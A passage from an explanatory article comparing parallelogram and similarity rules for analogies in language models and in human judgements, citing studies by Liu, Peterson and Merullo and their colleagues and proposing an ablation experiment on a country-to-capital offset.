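| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.006 (not significant) | 0.041 |

Among the four open models, the one whose internal geometry best matched people's ratings had only the third-largest advantage, and the one with the worst match had the largest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but nothing here suggests that parallelograms inside a model improve its analogies. Even the GloVe correlation of 0.19 corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in ratings.

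The models' advantage over people is also small, and comes mostly from the weaker answers. People gave a wide range of less common completions, while the models mostly repeated a few. The most common answer made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people and two were slightly worse.

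Parallelogram fit in GloVe still helped explain which answers people preferred. The more a model's answers fit the parallelogram better than people's did, the larger the model's advantage in ratings (coefficient 0.205). Greater similarity to the third word of the analogy was associated with a smaller advantage (−0.097).

Similarity to the third word did better at a different job, which was predicting everything that people and models answered. Liu and colleagues ranked a vocabulary of 2.2 million words by each rule and looked up where the actual answers fell:

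| Share of answers in the top 0.1% of the ranking | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Similarity to the third word | 84% | 89% |

Similarity also had the better average rank, by about 27,000 places for people's answers and 13,000 for the models'. But the worst-ranked 1% of answers account for half of the parallelogram's average rank for people and 80% of it for the models. Near the top of the list, the parallelogram rule finds more answers than similarity does, up to about the 33rd word for people's answers and the 80th for the models'.

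### What people's answers add

Peterson and colleagues had already found this split in people's answers. The similarity rule they used, which psychologists proposed in 1993, does not compare offsets. If a is closer to a\* than to b, the rule selects an answer near b, and otherwise one near a\*.

They also found that people's judgements of how alike two relations are were not symmetric and broke the triangle inequality. The angle between two offsets is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. For example, if one pair's offset is within 20 degrees of a second pair's, and the second is within 20 degrees of a third's, then the first and third are at most 40 degrees apart. So no arrangement of words as points could reproduce people's judgements exactly by comparing offsets this way. The parallelogram also matched people's judgements much better for some of the ten types of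 relation than for others.

Liu and colleagues interpret the earlier result more favourably to the parallelogram, suggesting that people often fail to come up with a good analogy but prefer one that fits a parallelogram when they see it. They note that Peterson and colleagues partly attributed the success of similarity rules to people being rushed or confused. The models' answers show the same pattern, although models are under no time pressure. A simpler explanation is that good answers are usually both similar to b and in the right relation to it, as *queen* is to *king*. Either way, a rule's success at predicting which answers people like is not evidence of how a person or a model finds them.

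### Reconciling the two results

An additive step in GPT-2 is compatible with weak parallelograms in newer models, partly because the experiments examined different hidden states. Merullo and colleagues added their vector to the last token's hidden state in late layers, where the model forms its answer. Liu and colleagues measured the vectors of the words themselves, alone or inside the completed analogy. A model can look up *China* at one token position, copy it to another and add a capital vector there, while its hidden states for the words *China* and *Beijing* differ in many other ways.

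The additive step appeared in tasks such as capitals and past tense, on which static embeddings also do well. But most of the 846 analogies use looser relations, such as beggar : poor or joke : laughter, which often have several good answers. For these, the model could use something closer to a function vector, which starts a computation that depends on the word it receives. It could then produce good analogies without a common offset.

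Neither study tests whether a current model needs the average country-to-capital offset. The BLOOM experiment removed whole feed-forward networks, which can't isolate the offset's role because it destroys many other abilities too. A more specific test would estimate the offset from some countries, remove only that direction from the hidden states while the model answers questions about other countries, and check whether it can still name their capitals. Shuffled pairs would not work as a control, since they have the same average offset. Better controls would be removing a random direction, removing the offset of an unrelated relation, and asking about the same countries' languages or currencies. If the model uses the country-to-capital offset, removing it should impair only the answers about capitals.
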